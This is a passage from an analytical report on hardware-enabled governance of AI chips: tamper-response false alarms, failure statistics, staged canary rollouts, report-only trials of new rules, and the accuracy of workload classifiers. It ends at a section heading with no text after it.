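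A false alarm in a PUF enclosure would look like a failure to start. Warming the chip might bring the key back if cold had shifted the measurements, but the key would be gone if the enclosure had warped. The problem could stay hidden until a power cut forced a whole data centre to recalculate its keys.

### What FIPS 140-3 tests

FIPS 140-3, the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels. According to AMD's *Physical Security* (2024), a Level 3 module must detect and respond to tampering at its removable covers and doors, and a Level 4 module must do so across its entire enclosure.

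Abnormal voltage or temperature can make a chip misbehave in ways that expose its secrets. At Level 3, a maker can either build in protection against these conditions or have the module tested under them. Level 4 requires the built-in protection and a defence against fault induction, in which an attacker deliberately causes errors (atsec's *FIPS 140 3 vs 140 2* (2024)).

AMD says these rules aim to keep the module secure when an accident or an attacker pushes it outside its normal range. A module that erased its keys at the first odd reading would meet that aim. IBM's instructions to its customers fit AMD's description better than the broader one in Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*. That page, by a company that sells HSMs, says that Level 4 mandates "operation in hostile conditions", which might suggest that a certified module keeps working through them. A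 Level 4 certificate is therefore good evidence that a module responds to attacks, but little evidence of how well it avoids false alarms.

There are also few certified devices to learn from. Petrie and Aarne counted four with the top rating, Level 4, in April 2025, sold by IBM and Private Machines. One IBM model, the 4769, earned its rating under the older FIPS 140-2, which is being retired, so NIST's *Certificate #4079* now has "historical" status. Utimaco said its module was still going through Level 4 validation.

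### Batteries, heat and handling

According to the installation manual for the 4769 card (IBM, 2021), if tampering "or accident" triggers any sensor, the card erases its protected memory, including the key it needs to operate. The card is then permanently inoperable, even though its hardware is undamaged.

Much of the manual is about avoiding this. A card in storage must stay between 1 and 60 °C, and a card in transit between −34 and 60 °C. IBM recommends shipping the card in its original box, with foam and bags of temperature-regulating gel, and using the same packaging if it might travel in an aircraft hold or sit in a parked car. Even then, IBM does not guarantee that the card will arrive unharmed.

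Battery changes are another risk. The technician must first power the card through a USB cable, because losing power while the batteries are out erases the memory. IBM's *POWER7 information* says that removing an older card's batteries incorrectly sets off the tamper sensors, and that letting its circuits touch a conductive surface can ruin the card.

A bank can follow these instructions for a few cards, but the operators of a governed fleet would have to follow them for far more chips. Suppose a million chips each needed a new battery every five years, and technicians accidentally destroyed one chip in every thousand battery changes (invented figures). Maintenance would then destroy 200 chips a year. Chips installed together would also have batteries of the same age, so many of those batteries could be weak when a long power cut came.

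Thales' *Tamper Events* lists similar causes for its Luna HSMs: high or low temperature, abnormal voltage, removal of the card, an opened chassis, and a removed or empty battery. But neither IBM nor Thales gives a false-alarm rate, and there appears to be no published rate for any comparable device. The warnings show that accidental erasure can happen, but not whether it affects one card in a hundred each year or one in a million.

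### How often accelerators fail anyway

Accelerators already fail often enough that operators plan for it. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes, or about 18 a year per 100 GPUs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives a peak mean time between failures of 56.6 hours for a cluster of 3,000 GPUs, or about 5 a year per 100. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, including planned ones, or about 20 a year per 100.

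The newest figure needs more care because it depends on an assumed failure rate. *MCCL* (2026), published in October, estimates that if each network link lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would probably have its first failure within half an hour. In production data from Alibaba, cited in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, links failed at a rate of 0.057% a month, about 29 times lower than the rate *MCCL* assumes.

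Two other reports give failure rates without specifying whether they refer to chips or whole servers. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of monthly hardware failure rates of 2–5%, with many failures needing vendor repair. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose daily failure rate fell from 2% to 0.1% after engineers dealt with recurring faults. The first enclosures for AI chips could well go through a similar early period of frequent faults, but with permanent losses instead of restarts.

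A false-alarm rate of 0.1% a year would be tiny compared with any of these numbers. A 100,000-chip cluster would have one false alarm every three or four days, compared with a failure every half hour. But a false alarm that blows a chip's fuses would make the chip permanently unusable, whereas after most interruptions the operator restarts the job and gets the chip back, possibly after a repair.

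Ordinary failures would also create false alarms for inspectors. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator could frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone should investigate when it stops. At 5 to 20 failures per 100 chips a year, a fleet of a million chips would have roughly 140 to 550 failures a day. If only a tenth of those stopped the signal, inspectors would have 14 to 55 false alarms to investigate every day.

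Repairs are a bigger problem if one enclosure holds many chips. Petrie and Aarne say larger enclosures would be quicker to develop, but would prefer that nobody open them once they are sealed. At the same failure rates, a sealed rack of 72 accelerators would have 4 to 14 failures a year. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the rack can tolerate some failures. Without spares, technicians would have to open the rack regularly and could set off the alarm each time.

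### One thousand chips a year, or ten thousand in an afternoon

Take a fleet of one million chips, each with a 0.1% chance a year of a false alarm that destroys it (an invented rate). If the alarms are independent, the expected loss is

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 chips a year.

The standard deviation is about 32, so in 95% of years the loss would be between about 940 and 1,060. An operator could budget for this and keep spares.

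But chips in the same building share cooling and power, and chips of the same model share sensor settings. Suppose instead that the fleet occupies 100 halls of 10,000 chips each, and each hall has a 0.1% chance per year of a cooling failure that sets off every alarm in it. The average loss is still 1,000 chips a year. The average is also the same if there is a 0.1% chance per year of a shared fault that sets off every alarm in the fleet.

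| What sets off the alarms | Most years | Bad years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent faults in single chips | About 1,000 chips lost | Rarely more than 1,100 lost |
| A cooling failure in one hall | None lost, in about 90% of years | At least 10,000 lost, about one year in ten |
| A fault shared by the whole fleet | None lost | 1,000,000 lost, one year in a thousand |

An average false-alarm rate is therefore a poor measure of the danger. A maker could test chips for years and record a rate of 0.1% or lower without ever seeing the kind of event that destroys a hall of chips.

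A badly set temperature threshold is one plausible shared fault. Suppose each chip's hottest reading of the year follows a bell curve across the fleet, and the threshold is set so that only 0.1% of chips cross it, which is about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. If an engineer set it one standard deviation too low, about 18,000 chips in a million would cross it and be destroyed. At two standard deviations too low, the number would be about 138,000. A heatwave that raised every reading by the same amount would have the same effect.

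Ordinary accelerators slow down or switch off when they overheat, and usually work again once they have cooled. A tamper threshold would have to be well above the temperatures at which this happens. The limit for rapid temperature changes would also need to be set carefully, because a chip that loses power under full load cools quickly. If engineers chose that limit using idle chips, an ordinary power cut might set off the tamper alarm.

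### Provoked alarms and the isolated circuit

If a chip destroys itself when it detects tampering, anyone who can trigger that response can destroy the chip. *Provably safe systems* (2023) describes this risk for fuses and similar devices, which stop an adversary from taking over hardware but could also be used to deny service to its owner. An intruder who wants to use the chip has to avoid every sensor, but a saboteur has to set off only one, so more sensitive sensors make intrusion harder but sabotage easier.

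How much provoked tamper alarms add to existing risks depends on whether an attacker can trigger them remotely. Someone standing beside a server can already damage it in cruder ways, so an alarm that must be triggered on site makes sabotage only somewhat easier. A remote trigger would be far worse, because one person could disable chips in many countries.

To prevent tamper alarms from being triggered remotely, Petrie and colleagues propose a separate tamper circuit for flexHEG that no message, ruleset or firmware update could set off. This would protect well against a hacker or a careless authority, but outsiders would have to check that the circuit has no hidden connection. Petrie and Aarne themselves list the risk that a state might plant a flaw during design or manufacture that lets it sabotage accelerators with a signal or a timer.

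An isolated tamper circuit ignores messages, but it still has to react to heat and voltage, which other software in a data centre helps to control. A faulty update to the cooling system could therefore set off the alarms without sending the circuit a message.

If the circuit accepts no updates, correcting a bad threshold would require someone to visit every affected chip and perhaps open its tamper-resistant enclosure. If firmware can adjust the threshold, a signed but mistaken update could destroy the fleet, which the circuit's isolation was supposed to prevent. Petrie and colleagues describe the circuit only briefly and do not specify whether its threshold can be updated.

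### Reversible and permanent responses

Thales's Luna HSMs show that a milder response is practical. By default, heat, abnormal voltage, card removal or an opened chassis halts the module but leaves its contents intact, and a security officer can clear the alarm and restart it. Smaller deviations in temperature or voltage only produce a warning. If the module loses its battery, it deletes its users' data, but they can restore it from a backup.

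A tamper event resets the Thales module's hardware, so the module cannot report the cause until someone reboots it. Until then, the only symptom is a lost connection. If thousands of accelerators at a large site behaved this way, staff might spend the first hours looking for a network fault.

The case for permanent destruction is that the chip's owner may be the attacker. A state that openly abandoned an agreement could keep its halted chips and work on them indefinitely, with no inspector to stop it. Petrie and Aarne want the accelerator disabled before such an owner can remove the controls. A reversible lock also depends on the inspection that follows, since a skilled intruder would try to make a real break-in look like a false alarm.

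In data centres that inspectors can reach, however, permanently destroying chips when a tamper alarm goes off seems a poor trade-off. The owner would have trouble hiding an attack on thousands of chips, and a false alarm could cause a greater loss of computing power than the attack it was meant to prevent.

A designer could combine the two. Crossing narrow, adjustable limits on temperature or voltage would only lock the chip, while crossing fixed, much wider limits would trigger a separate circuit that destroys it. A bad update to the narrow limits could still lock the whole fleet, but the chips would survive. In the example of the overheated hall, 20 inspectors who each cleared 50 chips a day could return all 10,000 to service in ten days. But an intruder who stayed within the wide limits would face only a lock, so this arrangement would suit a treaty partner under regular inspection better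 than an owner who might expel the inspectors.

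## Staged rollout: what a small trial can detect

A tamper threshold set too low, or a cap in the wrong unit, does much less harm if only a few chips receive it before someone notices. A staged rollout therefore sends each update to a small first group, the canary, before the rest. How well this works depends on how closely the canary's response to the update matches that of the other chips.

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers, describes an experiment in which a small group, the canary, gets the change while a control group keeps the old version. Engineers compare the two over the same period. In Google's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests and the canary handles 5% of the traffic. The failure rate for the whole service is only 1%, which could be mistaken for ordinary noise, so engineers need separate figures for each group. Google advises against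 comparing the same machines before and after a change, because too many other things change over time.

The trial also needs a rule for when to stop. Engineers check the results repeatedly so they can halt a bad release early, but each check is another chance to mistake noise for a fault. If a standard test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when used once, checking it ten times at even intervals raises the false alarm rate to about 19%. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes this habit at Netflix and proposes sequential tests, which keep the false alarm rate below a chosen limit however often engineers look. A second rule ends the trial once any remaining difference is too small to matter, because the trial of a harmless release might otherwise never finish. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count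 Data* (2020) gives a related test for counts of errors or completed tasks, which would suit chips that log every job they finish or refuse.

Comparing only averages can miss a serious fault. A new version of Netflix's software could make a few waits for a video extremely long without changing the average wait, so Lindon and colleagues compare the whole range of results. Similarly, a bad ruleset could stop only the largest jobs without affecting the average job.

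### How many chips a canary needs

Suppose an update disables a share p of chips at random. Each canary chip escapes with probability 1 − p, and all n of them escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once in a canary of n chips, the authority needs (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the chance that the fault affects any one chip. This gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is almost −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, n is about 3/p. Detecting a fault that affects one chip in 10,000 therefore takes a canary of about 30,000 chips.

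Drug researchers use the same result in reverse and call it the rule of three. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, the upper 95% limit on its rate is 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as one age group. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero means little unless one knows how thoroughly, and for how long, the researchers looked.

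The 3/p rule assumes that engineers would recognise a single failure as caused by the update. But accelerators also fail for other reasons, perhaps 5 to 20 times a year per 100 chips on the figures given earlier. A canary group of 30,000 chips would have 4 to 16 ordinary failures a day, and the three extra failures from the faulty update would be easy to miss. At 12 ordinary failures a year per 100 chips, a one-day trial would need about 410,000 chips to have a 95% chance of detecting the fault with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

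Labelling failures better is easier than adding more chips to the trial. If each guarantee processor recorded which check had blocked a job, engineers could count only the kinds of failure the update might cause, and the 3/p rule would roughly hold again. A crashed guarantee processor could not record anything, so the host server would need to keep its own log.

### Faults that cluster

The formula also assumes that chips fail independently and that the canary is a random sample. Suppose a fleet of four million chips fills 400 halls of 10,000 (invented figures), and new firmware crashes on a server model found in only one hall. The fault affects one chip in 400, so a random canary of 30,000 chips would include about 75 of them and would almost certainly reveal it. But if the canary consists of three whole halls, its effective sample size for this fault is three rather than 30,000, and the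 chance that it includes the affected hall is 3 in 400, or 0.75%.

Taking 75 chips from every hall would solve this problem but create a worse one. If each hall runs one large job that needs all its chips, an update that locks every chip it reaches would stop work in all 400 halls, compared with three if the canary were three whole halls. A reasonable compromise is to test the update on a small but complete cluster for each combination of chip model, server type and region. However, under the rule for subgroups, ruling out a fault that affects one chip in 10,000 within each of 20 combinations would take 600,000 chips.

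*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) gives real examples from the system that monitors updates to Microsoft's Azure cloud. One update passed all the early stages of its rollout, then failed at a late stage in a region in the south of France, where it exposed an incompatibility with another component. The system stopped the update after it had affected three customer subscriptions. Incompatibility was among the most common problems the system caught, typically because engineers had tested an update on the latest hardware or software but some machines in use had older versions.

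Workloads can hide a fault too. In the earlier case, the cap was set a thousand times too low, at 10^23 operations. If a canary of 4,000 H100s running at their peak rate works on one job, the job reaches the cap in about three and a half hours. If the same chips run 500 separate jobs on eight chips each, no job reaches it for 72 days.

### Faults that appear late

A canary of any size will miss a fault whose trigger has not yet occurred. If a date error will lock every chip on 1 March, a trial in February will show a failure rate of zero, whether it includes four chips or four million. A trial will also miss a fault in startup code if the chips have not restarted. The fault in Google's quota check in June 2025 did not show up during the rollout because its trigger occurred only afterwards.

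Engineers can trigger some faults early by restarting the test chips, setting their clocks to later dates or loading unusual rules, but they have to wait for the others. Google recommends that a canary, or small trial, last at least as long as one unit of work. A web request takes a few seconds, but a chip's unit of work could be a training run of several months.

In another of Li and colleagues' cases, an update to network software installed new drivers but skipped the matching firmware on one hardware revision. Machines began crashing 24 to 72 hours later. Gandalf traced the crashes to the right update even though several others were in progress on the same clusters. Gandalf runs a fast check covering the hour before and after an update reaches each machine, and a slower one covering 30 days. Most catastrophic faults on Azure showed up within the first hour. This is somewhat reassuring,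 but Azure's servers get far more varied work in an hour than a training cluster does.

### A schedule for four million chips

Suppose an authority updates 0.1% of a four-million-chip fleet, then 1%, 10% and 100%, choosing chips at random. The table gives the chance at each stage that at least one updated chip has the fault, assuming faults are independent and easy to recognise.

| Share updated | Chips updated | Fault on 1 in 1,000 | Fault on 1 in 10,000 | Fault on 1 in 100,000 |
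|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,000 | 98% | 33% | 4% |
| 1% | 40,000 | Over 99.9% | 98% | 33% |
| 10% | 400,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| 100% | 4,000,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If none of the 4,000 chips in the first stage fails, the authority can be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than 3 chips in 4,000, or 3,000 chips in the whole fleet. A rarer fault can still be a nuisance for large jobs. If it affects one chip in 10,000, about 63% of jobs that use 10,000 chips will include at least one affected chip. But it cannot directly disable most of the fleet. If a mass outage follows a trial on a random sample with no reported failures, the trial probably lacked the fault's trigger or nobody recognised the symptoms.

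For this reason, the length of the pauses may matter more than the size of the early groups. Suppose a fault locks every chip 72 hours after installation. With 24-hour pauses, the authority would begin updating the last 3.6 million chips just as the first 4,000 locked. With four-day pauses, it would lose only those 4,000, but the final stage would not begin until day 12, too late for an urgent order.

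The last step is also very large. Li and colleagues report that Microsoft releases updates to internal and pilot groups first, then to a lightly used region and a busier one. It then updates one region in each pair before the other. An authority could similarly divide its last 90% by region, so that a fault with a local cause would leave other regions working.

### What Microsoft, Google and Meta measured

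Li and colleagues report the most detailed results. Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that hosts customers' machines. It blocked 99.2% of the suspicious updates before they reached the main production stage, and 92.4% of its alarms were correct. Li and colleagues also report 100% recall, meaning Gandalf missed no update that went on to cause a serious outage.

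In Azure's management services, Gandalf raised 39 alarms over more than 1,200 regional updates. Two of the alarms were false, and it missed two real faults. The paper gives its recall as 99.8%, but catching 37 of 39 faults is about 95%. The higher figure seems to be the share of all updates on which it missed nothing. Microsoft's own engineers wrote the paper, and they had no comparable group of updates without Gandalf.

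A correct alarm is of little use if people override it. When Gandalf stopped one update at the canary stage, the responsible team said the failures were unrelated and had the release manager override the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again at the pilot stage, and the team then found that its update was at fault. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes Google's equivalent, which evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day by testing whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control. The system learns what is normal for each service, so if engineers keep retrying a dangerous release, it eventually treats the dangerous behavior as normal.

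There are few estimates of how many incidents staging prevents. The navigation company Waze estimates that it prevents a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*. That is a useful reduction, but most incidents have other causes or need other defences.

Meta's experience is closer to a ruleset update, because it concerns configuration. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of a change tested on 20 servers and then on a cluster of thousands. The trials took about ten minutes, and a change then reached hundreds of thousands of servers in less than 15 seconds. By the formula above, a trial on 20 servers reliably detects a fault only if it affects at least about one server in seven.

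Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, report that configuration changes caused 16% of Facebook's service-level incidents. In their experience, few such failures come from typing errors, because reviewers catch those. More often, a valid new value exposes an old bug in the code, as at CrowdStrike. Sun and colleagues ran programs' existing tests with the actual values engineers planned to release and detected 62 of 64 past failures. An authority could test each new ruleset this way before any working chip received it.

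False alarms limit how many checks an operator can add. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, an account by a Meta engineer, explains that a change must pass the canary test of every service it might affect, so its overall chance of passing is the product of its chances on each test. In the engineer's invented example, a safe change passes three tests 86% of the time but six tests only 23% of the time. Dropping the least reliable of the six raises this to 76%. Meta finds unreliable tests by running them on a dummy setting that no program uses, so any failure must be a false alarm. Skipping the worst tests cut the average failure rate of canary runs to less than a third of what it had been, but a skipped test might have caught one large incident.

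The same calculation would apply to a governed fleet. If an authority ran 50 separate tests for different chip models, regions and workloads, and each had a 1% false-alarm rate, about 40% of sound updates would fail at least one test. Operators might then press the authority to override the results.

Meta still uses canaries and gradual release for configuration, and now also uses machine learning to reduce false alerts, according to its *Trust But Canary* (2026). Some changes are harder to stage. *Why do config changes keep coming up in major incidents?* (2021) tentatively suggests that configuration is more often inherently global than code. A cap on the total size of a job is an example. If half of a job's chips have the new cap and half have the old one, the lower cap may stop the whole job, and the trial no longer separates the two groups.

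### When the rule is meant to stop work

A fall in completed work after an ordinary software update is a sign of a fault, but after a new restriction on AI chips it may be a sign that the rule is working. Microsoft's engineers face a simple version of this problem when an update makes servers restart, and they can configure Gandalf to ignore restarts during that rollout. An authority could not ignore blocked jobs, because wrongful blocks are the fault it most needs to find.

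Before the trial, the authority could forecast how many jobs the rule will block. It would publish which kinds of job the rule should stop, how many of those jobs the canary chips normally run, and how many wrongful blocks it would tolerate. The forecast would be better if the authority first ran the rule in report-only mode, which records the jobs the rule would block without stopping them.

The authority would then run test jobs with known answers on the canary chips. If 3,000 jobs that should be permitted all run normally, the statistical rule of three puts the rate of wrongful blocks for jobs of that kind below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Google warns that artificial traffic covers a program's code well but misses many states of a live system, so the test jobs should resemble real customers' work as closely as possible.

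Forbidden test jobs are harder to arrange, because even 100,000 chips would need days to reach a cap of 10^26 operations. The designer could let a test job start with its operation counter just below the cap. This need not create a loophole if the chip accepts only starting values above the true count, since a higher count can only make the job reach the cap sooner.

Finally, the authority would compare the real jobs that the rule blocked with the forecast. It should count the wrongful blocks separately, because a total can look right by accident. In this invented trial of 20,000 jobs, the total matches exactly and the rule is badly wrong:

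| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden jobs blocked | 190 | 90 |
| Permitted jobs blocked | 10 | 110 |
| All jobs blocked | 200 | 200 |

Reviewing a random 30 of the blocked jobs would turn up about 16 wrongful blocks, whereas the forecast implies one or two. If every blocked job were reviewed, 20 wrongful blocks would be a sensible limit, because if the true average were ten, only about one trial in 300 would reach 20 by chance. Either check requires someone to look at the jobs, and the flexHEG designs are meant to spare owners from revealing such details. Owners could volunteer evidence when they appealed against a block, but an owner with a forbidden job would also have a reason to appeal.

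### Operators who move their work

A cloud company that tests an update on some of its own machines also controls the machines it compares them with. An authority would be testing its rule on chips that other firms own, and those firms could respond to the test. The owner of a flexHEG chip installs the updates, so it would know which chips had the new rule and could move any job the rule might block to its other chips.

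If operators moved 90% of the jobs that the rule was likely to stop, the canary in the table above would block about 19 forbidden jobs instead of 190. The low count might suggest that the rule has few side effects or that it fails to catch forbidden jobs, though the forbidden test jobs would show whether it catches them. The moved jobs would include the borderline ones, which the rule is most likely to misjudge. The control group would also become less comparable because it had taken on the moved jobs.

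Picking chips at random does not prevent this if the operator can see which chips were picked. The authority could put all of an operator's chips in the same group, so that the operator could move its jobs only to chips rented from another firm. But a fleet with 20 large operators would then give the authority a sample of 20 at most, and a single operator might own more than the 1% of the fleet that the authority wanted to update. Comparing each operator's mix of jobs with its mix in earlier months would at least reveal large shifts, although Google considers this kind of before-and-after comparison risky.

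### Who goes first

Assigning whole operators also binds some competitors before others. On the schedule with four-day pauses, a firm in the first group could lose a training run on day 1 while its rivals kept training until day 12 or later. In 12 days at peak speed, a rival with 100,000 H100s could do about 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the cap used in these examples, and finish the kind of model the rule was meant to prevent. A state that installed an update before its rival would also take the greater risk of an outage.

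Each way of sharing the burden weakens the experiment. Taking 1% of every operator's chips is fair, but makes it easy for operators to move work to their other chips. Paying volunteers would attract firms that don't expect the rule to affect them. Drawing lots for each update would even out the burden over many updates, but a firm could still lose its most important run in the first one.

An authority could roll out the software in stages but switch on the new limit everywhere on the same date. That would be fair and would catch code that crashes on installation, but it would leave the limit untested, much as Google's quota check was. The authority could therefore rent a few thousand chips of each common type and enforce the new limit on those first. No competitor would lose a training run, and nobody could move work off the chips to avoid the test. However, the rented chips would run only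 the jobs the authority thought to include.

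## Running a rule in report-only mode before it binds

In report-only mode, each chip checks its real jobs against the new rule and records whether the rule would allow them, while the old rule still decides what runs. Because the new rule doesn't stop any work, an authority could try it on the whole fleet at once. In a staged rollout, a new restriction stops some firms' work before others', so the authority has to choose who goes first.

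### Working examples

Content Security Policy (CSP) lets a website tell visitors' browsers which sources may supply a page's scripts, images and other content. It was originally meant to stop scripts injected by attackers, but a policy that omits a legitimate source will break the page. A website can therefore send the policy under a report-only label first. The browser loads everything as usual and reports each item the policy would have blocked. To enforce the policy, the operator sends it under the ordinary label. A site can also use both labels at once, enforcing an old policy while it tests a stricter one.

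DMARC is a standard against forged email. The owner of a domain, such as example.com, publishes a policy for messages that appear to come from the domain but fail authentication. With the policy "none", the owner asks receiving servers to deliver these messages normally, and can also ask for reports on them. The owner might learn from the reports that a contractor's newsletters fail the checks. Once the owner has fixed such problems, it can ask servers to mark failing messages as spam ("quarantine") or refuse them ("reject").

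SELinux, which restricts what each program on a Linux machine may do, has a permissive mode that logs forbidden actions but allows them. An administrator can apply it to the whole machine or to one program, correct the policy, and then switch to enforcing mode. Google Cloud similarly lets an administrator run a dry-run policy beside the live one and see in a log which requests it would have denied. On Microsoft's Azure, the administrator changes a policy's effect from "audit" to "deny" to start enforcing it.

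Interpreting the reports is much harder than switching to enforcement, which usually means changing a word or a setting. In *Why Is CSP Failing?*, Weissbacher, Lauinger and Robertson (2014) collected more than 10 million reports from four websites in report-only mode. They also tried to generate policies semi-automatically for a set of popular sites, and concluded that automated methods were not enough.

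### How many users never leave monitoring mode

In *Complex Security Policy?* (2020), Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to follow 10,000 popular websites from 2012 to 2018. Of the 449 that tested a policy on page content in report-only mode, 251 (56%) never enforced one. That share may be somewhat too high, because sites that began testing late in 2018 had little time to finish. There seems to be no newer measurement, and *Fetch Me If You Can*, published in October 2026, still cites this one.

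Most sites skip the report-only trial. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) found an enforced policy on 170,057 of 819,002 sites and a report-only policy on 9,979. Fewer than 5% of the enforced policies were set up to collect browser reports, so most of these operators would not learn from the browser that they had blocked something legitimate.

Monitoring is far more common with DMARC. Helme found DMARC records for 398,597 sites, and 51.4% of those records were monitor-only. An analysis for the Internet Society found that 46.9% of 458,467 domains with a record fully enforced it, a share that had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days. Another Internet Society comparison put enforcement at 64.0%, so the result depends a good deal on which domains are sampled and perhaps on what counts as enforcement.

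These snapshots cannot distinguish a domain that began monitoring last week from one that has monitored for ten years. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because it scanned the same 100,000 domains daily from April to December 2025. Of the 19,625 domains that monitored and received reports at the start, 968 rejected all failing mail eight months later and another 1,257 at least quarantined it, about 11% in total. At that pace, half of them would take nearly four years to start enforcing.

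Of the 28,133 domains that enforced nothing in April, 8,508 had given no address for reports, so their owners were never running a trial. Google and Yahoo require large senders to have a DMARC record, but they accept one that enforces nothing and requests no reports. Other owners are afraid of losing real mail. An email administrator quoted in *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) said that owners may fear they have "forgotten something". This fear has some basis, since Länge and colleagues saw domains adopt quarantine and then drop DMARC, probably because of false positives.

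Domain owners have reason to delay enforcement, because acting too early loses them their own mail, while much of the benefit of enforcing goes to people who would have received forgeries. A chip authority may be more likely to rush the trial than to prolong it, because enforcing too early would stop other firms' work. But if the authority needs every member's signature to start enforcing, one reluctant state could keep a rule in report-only mode indefinitely. In either case, the members should agree before the trial on when it will end.

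### A trial on governed chips

The authority would sign a ruleset containing both the current rule and the candidate. If the candidate were mislabeled as binding, chips would enforce it immediately, so they should treat any new rule as report-only until they receive a separate signed order to enforce it.

The guarantee processor would check each job against both the current rule and the candidate rule, but only the current rule could close the interlock. If the candidate would have blocked a job, the processor would record the time, the rule version, the check that failed, the measured value and the limit. It would also count the jobs that passed and those it could not evaluate. A job that breaks the candidate rule keeps running and may break it thousands more times, so the authority should count the jobs the candidate would have blocked rather than the log entries.

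The log has to be selective. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full description of a chip's operations would take about 10 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a job on 100,000 chips would produce about 86 terabytes a day. The processor could keep details of the jobs the rule would have blocked and of a small random sample of the jobs that passed. Without that sample, reviewers would have little chance of finding forbidden jobs that the rule had missed.

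### Who may read the logs

Petrie and Aarne discuss several ways to keep compliance logs private that a trial could borrow. The chip could take snapshots of its memory at random times and store only their hashes (short fingerprints) in secure hardware. The owner would keep the snapshots, and an auditor could later check that they matched the hashes. Alternatively, the logs could stay on site unless there was an incident, or regulators could get access after a delay, when the technical secrets in them were less valuable.

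The authority needs the trial results before it enforces the rule, so a log that stays sealed or is released after a long delay is no use. It would be better for each owner to keep its detailed log while the guarantee processors send the authority signed totals for each check. Even then, if a region has only one firm capable of a huge training run, the authority could infer from a single would-be block under "job too large" who is training and roughly when. The authority could combine regions before reading the totals, but it might then miss a local fault.

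The rules can also use less revealing data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier (a program that sorts jobs into types) that recognises training with 98.2% accuracy. The classifier uses nine measurements a second from each chip, including power, temperature and memory use, but no code, training data or model weights.

### When a classifier is wrong

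Enforcing a cap on operations only requires counting them, but a rule that allows people to use finished models and forbids training new ones requires a classifier. Petrie and Aarne expect such classifiers to produce false positives. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed reliable, privacy-preserving classification as an unsolved problem, and recent experiments show that much work remains.

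Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the 30-second periods in which a chip was not training. At that rate, a chip doing only permitted work all day would get about 88 false flags over 2,880 periods. Requiring several flags in a row would reduce false alarms, though probably by less than if the errors were independent, because an unusual job that causes one false flag tends to cause more.

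In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 GPU. Their classifier separated training, use of finished models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) then tried their two published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. The one hardened against evasion flagged every recorded period of prefill, the stage in which a language model reads its prompt, as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of prefill but completely missed one disguised training run.

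If an authority had enforced the hardened version, chatbots everywhere could have stopped working. A report-only trial would have exposed the problem within minutes, because almost every request to a language model includes prefill.

Kimpson's method learns what the owner's declared work looks like and flags anything else. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one GPU. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if that rate held, a million chips would raise about 2.7 million alarms a day. A rule that blocked a job at every alarm would be unworkable. Kimpson treats an alarm as a reason to investigate.

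For classifiers that produce a score, the log should include both the score and the verdict. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator might accept more false flags to catch more hidden training, while a cloud company would prefer fewer. With the scores logged, the authority could compare thresholds after the trial without running it again. Petrie and Aarne suggest applying new classifiers to old logs to find past breaches, and the authority could likewise test a corrected draft of a rule on the trial logs. But operators who expect their logs to be rechecked may be reluctant to log much in a trial.

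### Who decides that a block was wrong

The chip records only that the rule would have blocked a job, so someone has to decide whether the job was permitted. Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer may not want to reveal its workload to prove that a flag was false. They suggest it could instead reproduce the false positive on a different, harmless job.

A harmless job that triggers the same flag is good proof that the classifier has a fault, but it doesn't prove that the original job was permitted. A firm secretly training a forbidden model could look for such a job too. The authority should therefore use these examples to correct the rule, and should not count each one as a wrongful block. Developers have little reason to prepare examples during a trial that doesn't block their jobs, so the authority may have to ask for them or pay for them.

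Customers' descriptions of their jobs could help identify mistaken blocks. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies collect declarations of what customers are running and use them as a reference point. If the rule would have blocked a job declared as permitted, a reviewer would examine the case. The cloud company knows its customers but profits from their work, and the authority may be reluctant to find fault with its own rule, so neither should have the final word on whether the block would have been a mistake. Independent reviewers could examine a random sample of these cases on site and publish only the totals.

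Petrie and Aarne also suggest that a language model running locally could review the logs. This would help protect privacy, since the developer would have good evidence that no other information was leaving the site. In a trial, people would still need to check a sample of the model's decisions, especially if it used the same clues as the classifier it was checking.

### What 100,000 clean jobs can establish

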